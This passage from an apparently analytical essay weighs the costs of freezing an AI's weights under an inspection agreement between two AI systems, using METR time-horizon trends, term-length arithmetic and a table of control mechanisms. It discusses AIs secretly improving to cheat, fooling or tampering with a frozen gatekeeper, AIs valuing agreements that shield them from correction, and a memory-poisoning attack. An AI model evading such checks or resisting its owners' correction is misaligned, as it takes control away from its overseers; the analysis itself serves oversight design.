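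The theorem also assumes that training will find the rule, which fine-tuning a large network doesn't guarantee. Xu and colleagues cite one comparison in which fine-tuning and examples in the context worked about equally well on new cases. In another, agents did better when they stored their reflections in the weights, especially on new types of question. Nobody has compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power. Xu and colleagues say their claim about performance would fail in any subject where a fixed model with notes consistently kept up.

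How much B loses by being frozen therefore depends on how well it could reason from notes on the day of the inspection. A and B can measure this beforehand by giving B notes on single faults and testing it on pairs of faults. If B does well, the frozen novice argument gives it little reason to refuse freezing.

Removing the notes restores the B that was inspected. Xu and colleagues regard this as a weakness, but it makes notes attractive to A, because learning in the weights can't be removed the same way. However, an outsider who gets a false note into B's memory can influence every later session. Xu and colleagues cite an attack that planted instructions this way 98.2 per cent of the time.

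### Whether a fixed AI is safer

Behdin and colleagues also discuss the argument that freezing is safer because developers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, list the ways it fails and establish its performance limits before release. They reply that the world will change anyway, so fixed policies either "degrade unsafely" or need people to step in, which has risks of its own. For example, even a robot arm that repeats one movement all day slowly loses accuracy as its joints wear.

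B has too many possible inputs for A to test them all, but the freeze keeps A's test results valid. As the world changes, B will still face situations that A never tested.

The reply about decline treats all failures alike, but A cares mostly about failures that affect its own safety. If B gets worse at predicting the temperature of its pumps, B's owner loses money, but A may be just as safe. The decline threatens A if B begins to mistake a new type of maintenance robot for an intruder. Continued learning might prevent that mistake, but it might also weaken B's commitment to the agreement, just as training on even harmless data sometimes made the models described earlier less safe.

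Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that get a reliable measure of their results after release. B has such a measure for its cooling, since it can compare the temperature with the target. It has none for its promise, because a betrayal might happen only once and end the agreement. Their argument therefore supports letting B's cooling system learn, but gives little support for doing the same with the part that keeps the promise. They also advise operators to test a learning system continually and keep a fallback policy ready in case it misbehaves. Operators can rely on a fallback only if they have tested it and it hasn't changed since.

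### Repairs and corrections

A freeze also stops B's owner from repairing it. Suppose a customer discovers a message that makes B reveal other customers' data. An attacker who learns of the message can use it until the agreement ends, because nobody may retrain B to resist it. A freeze that covered the whole program would also block repairs outside the weights. Anthropic had to change its software to correct the serving faults of August 2025, and that change would have breached such a freeze.

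The owner can still put a filter in front of B that blocks the harmful message. The agreement could allow this if the filter can only withhold ordinary customers' requests and cannot alter anything that relates to A. Permitted updates cover other repairs the parties foresaw.

Discovering that B pursues a goal its developers never intended would be more serious. They would normally correct this with further training, which the freeze forbids. Two AIs might value an agreement partly because it protects them from correction, and their owners would then have good reason to refuse it. At the least, an owner should be able to switch B off without A's consent. A would lose any services that B owed it, but B cannot attack while it isn't running. The owner could then correct B and ask A to inspect the new version before running it on the machines.

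### How far a frozen AI falls behind

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in terms of how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites The Information. Over a year this gives

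growth in task length = 2<sup>12/3.6</sup> ≈ 10

If B could handle a week's work when it was frozen, the leading models a year later would handle about ten weeks' work. This figure depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave several estimates of it for different sets of models. The table shows the length of the tasks the leading models would handle, as a multiple of B's.

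| Doubling time | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The calculation assumes that the trend continues, that B started level with the leading models and would have stayed level without the freeze, and that better notes or tools don't help B in the meantime. Errors in timing the human testers probably matter less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that these errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change in the doubling time would put the one-year figure between 8 and 13.

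A bigger limitation is that most of the tasks have answers a program can check, and progress on them may not carry over to work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure had also grown far more slowly than the extrapolation implied.

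A tenfold gap in task length also doesn't mean that B's work is worth a tenth as much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If B's customers only ask for an hour's work, they may not notice the freeze.

A freeze of a given length may now leave a model further behind than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with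 an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if models from other developers are included. Halving the 3.6 months to account for this acceleration would be a mistake, because these estimates use a different measure and recent doubling times already include part of any acceleration.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If so, the pace without that help would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of double. A freeze would therefore hurt most if B were helping to build its own successor, because B's help would stay the same while competitors' AIs gave more each month. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis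 of possible bottlenecks.

### Freezing both sides

B loses less if A is frozen too, because neither can pull ahead. Suppose data centres share customers in proportion to the length of task their AIs can handle, and that an AI improves tenfold in a year unless it is frozen. The table shows the resulting pattern, though real markets are more complicated.

| Situation after one year | A's share | B's share | Outsider's share |
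|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider, only B frozen | 91% | 9% | – |
| No outsider, A and B both frozen | 50% | 50% | – |
| One outsider, nobody frozen | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One outsider, A and B both frozen | 8% | 8% | 83% |

If A and B are the only competitors, a shared freeze leaves their relative positions unchanged, but they and their customers still miss a year of progress. A single outsider that keeps improving would take most of their business and soon be a greater danger to each of them than they are to each other.

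A shared freeze also makes cheating more tempting, because a party that secretly improves will face a rival that cannot respond. Secret improvement may be easier to police than a secret change of goals, since matching a year's progress at the frontier would normally take a training run too large to hide from A. Outsiders weaken this protection too, because B could get a finished model from one of them without training anything. A would therefore have to control which models B's machines load as well as how much they train.

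The parties could agree that the freeze ends automatically when an outsider gets too far ahead. If it ended once the leading outsider could handle tasks twice as long as they can, it would last about 3.6 months at the current rate of progress. Bringing the outsider into the agreement would allow a longer freeze, but every new member needs inspecting and has its own reasons to cheat.

### Short terms

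An agreement with a fixed term lets B's owner update or replace B at regular intervals. B stays frozen during each term, and A inspects the new version before the next term begins.

The best length depends on how much an inspection costs and how quickly B goes out of date. Suppose an inspection costs B the equivalent of I days' output, and B loses a further share r of its output for each day since its last update. Over a term of T days, its average loss is

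I / T + r × T / 2

This is smallest when T = √(2I / r). If an inspection uses up three days' output and B loses 0.1 per cent for each day it is out of date, the best term is about 77 days, with an average loss of 8 per cent. The loss would be 43 per cent with weekly terms, nearly all of it from inspections, and 19 per cent with yearly terms. If progress made B go out of date twice as fast, the best term would fall to 55 days.

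A may want longer terms than this, because inspectors could miss something in each new version. At the 2 per cent risk per update assumed earlier, five inspections a year would lower A's confidence from 90 to 81 per cent. That is acceptable for a deal with moderate stakes, but not for one in which A could lose everything.

If A's guards are still away when B's freeze lapses at the end of a term, A faces an AI it hasn't inspected and has no protection. The freeze should therefore outlast the rest of the agreement by long enough for A to put its guards back. If B has passed the new inspection by then, A can leave its guards where they are.

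### Freezing only the part that handles the agreement

B can avoid most of these losses by freezing only the gatekeeper network or another narrow delegate. The rest of B can then learn, receive repairs and keep up with competitors.

The frozen part can fall behind as B improves. After a year, a much more capable B may find inputs that fool a gatekeeper built to withstand its earlier version. B controls many of the gatekeeper's inputs and can practise on a copy of the gatekeeper if it has one. A gatekeeper that reads long messages would need regular replacement, perhaps each time B improves substantially.

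A gatekeeper that reads only a few yes-or-no sensors doesn't have this problem. A can test every combination of readings, so, like the program that has solved checkers, it has nothing more to learn. A cleverer B could still tamper with the sensors or find another way into A's half, but it couldn't persuade the gatekeeper. But such a gatekeeper can't respond to anything the sensors don't report, so it may keep the connection shut in an emergency when both sides would want it open.

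### What each mechanism costs

How much each mechanism below limits B depends on which others are used with it. Freezing B's weights limits it much less if it may keep notes, and restricting its notes limits it less if it may update its weights. Doing both would leave B unable to learn anything that lasts beyond a session.

| Mechanism | What it secures | Running cost | Adaptability lost | Cheapest partial version |
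|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights with attestation | The inspected network makes B's decisions | A few per cent of speed on suitable chips | New skills, and repairs to the network | Freeze only the gatekeeper |
| Ban on further training | B trains no changed copy on machines that A can watch | Inspectors, instruments and perhaps new chips | All learning in the weights on those machines | Ban only large training runs |
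| Permitted updates | Every declared change passes A's tests | One inspection per update | Changes that the parties didn't foresee | Allow one small adapter for a named job |
| Deterministic execution | A can reproduce B's decisions from the recorded input | About 4–15% of speed | None, but opponents may find B easier to predict | Apply it only to decisions that concern A |
| Restrictions on context and memory | B's reading changes its conduct less | Time to review notes and approve inputs | Much of what B would learn from experience | Give B a reviewed library that it cannot edit |
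| Tripwires | A can restore its defences when B drifts | A few dollars a year for the simplest checks, plus pauses after false alarms | Harmless changes that look like drift | Check a hash before the connection opens |
| Frozen delegate | The named assets stay under agreed control | Joint construction and a protected machine | Only the delegate's own learning | Use a lock that reads a few sensors |
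| Short terms | A's inspection never gets very old | One inspection per term | Improvements that have to wait for the next term | Re-inspect only the parts that changed |
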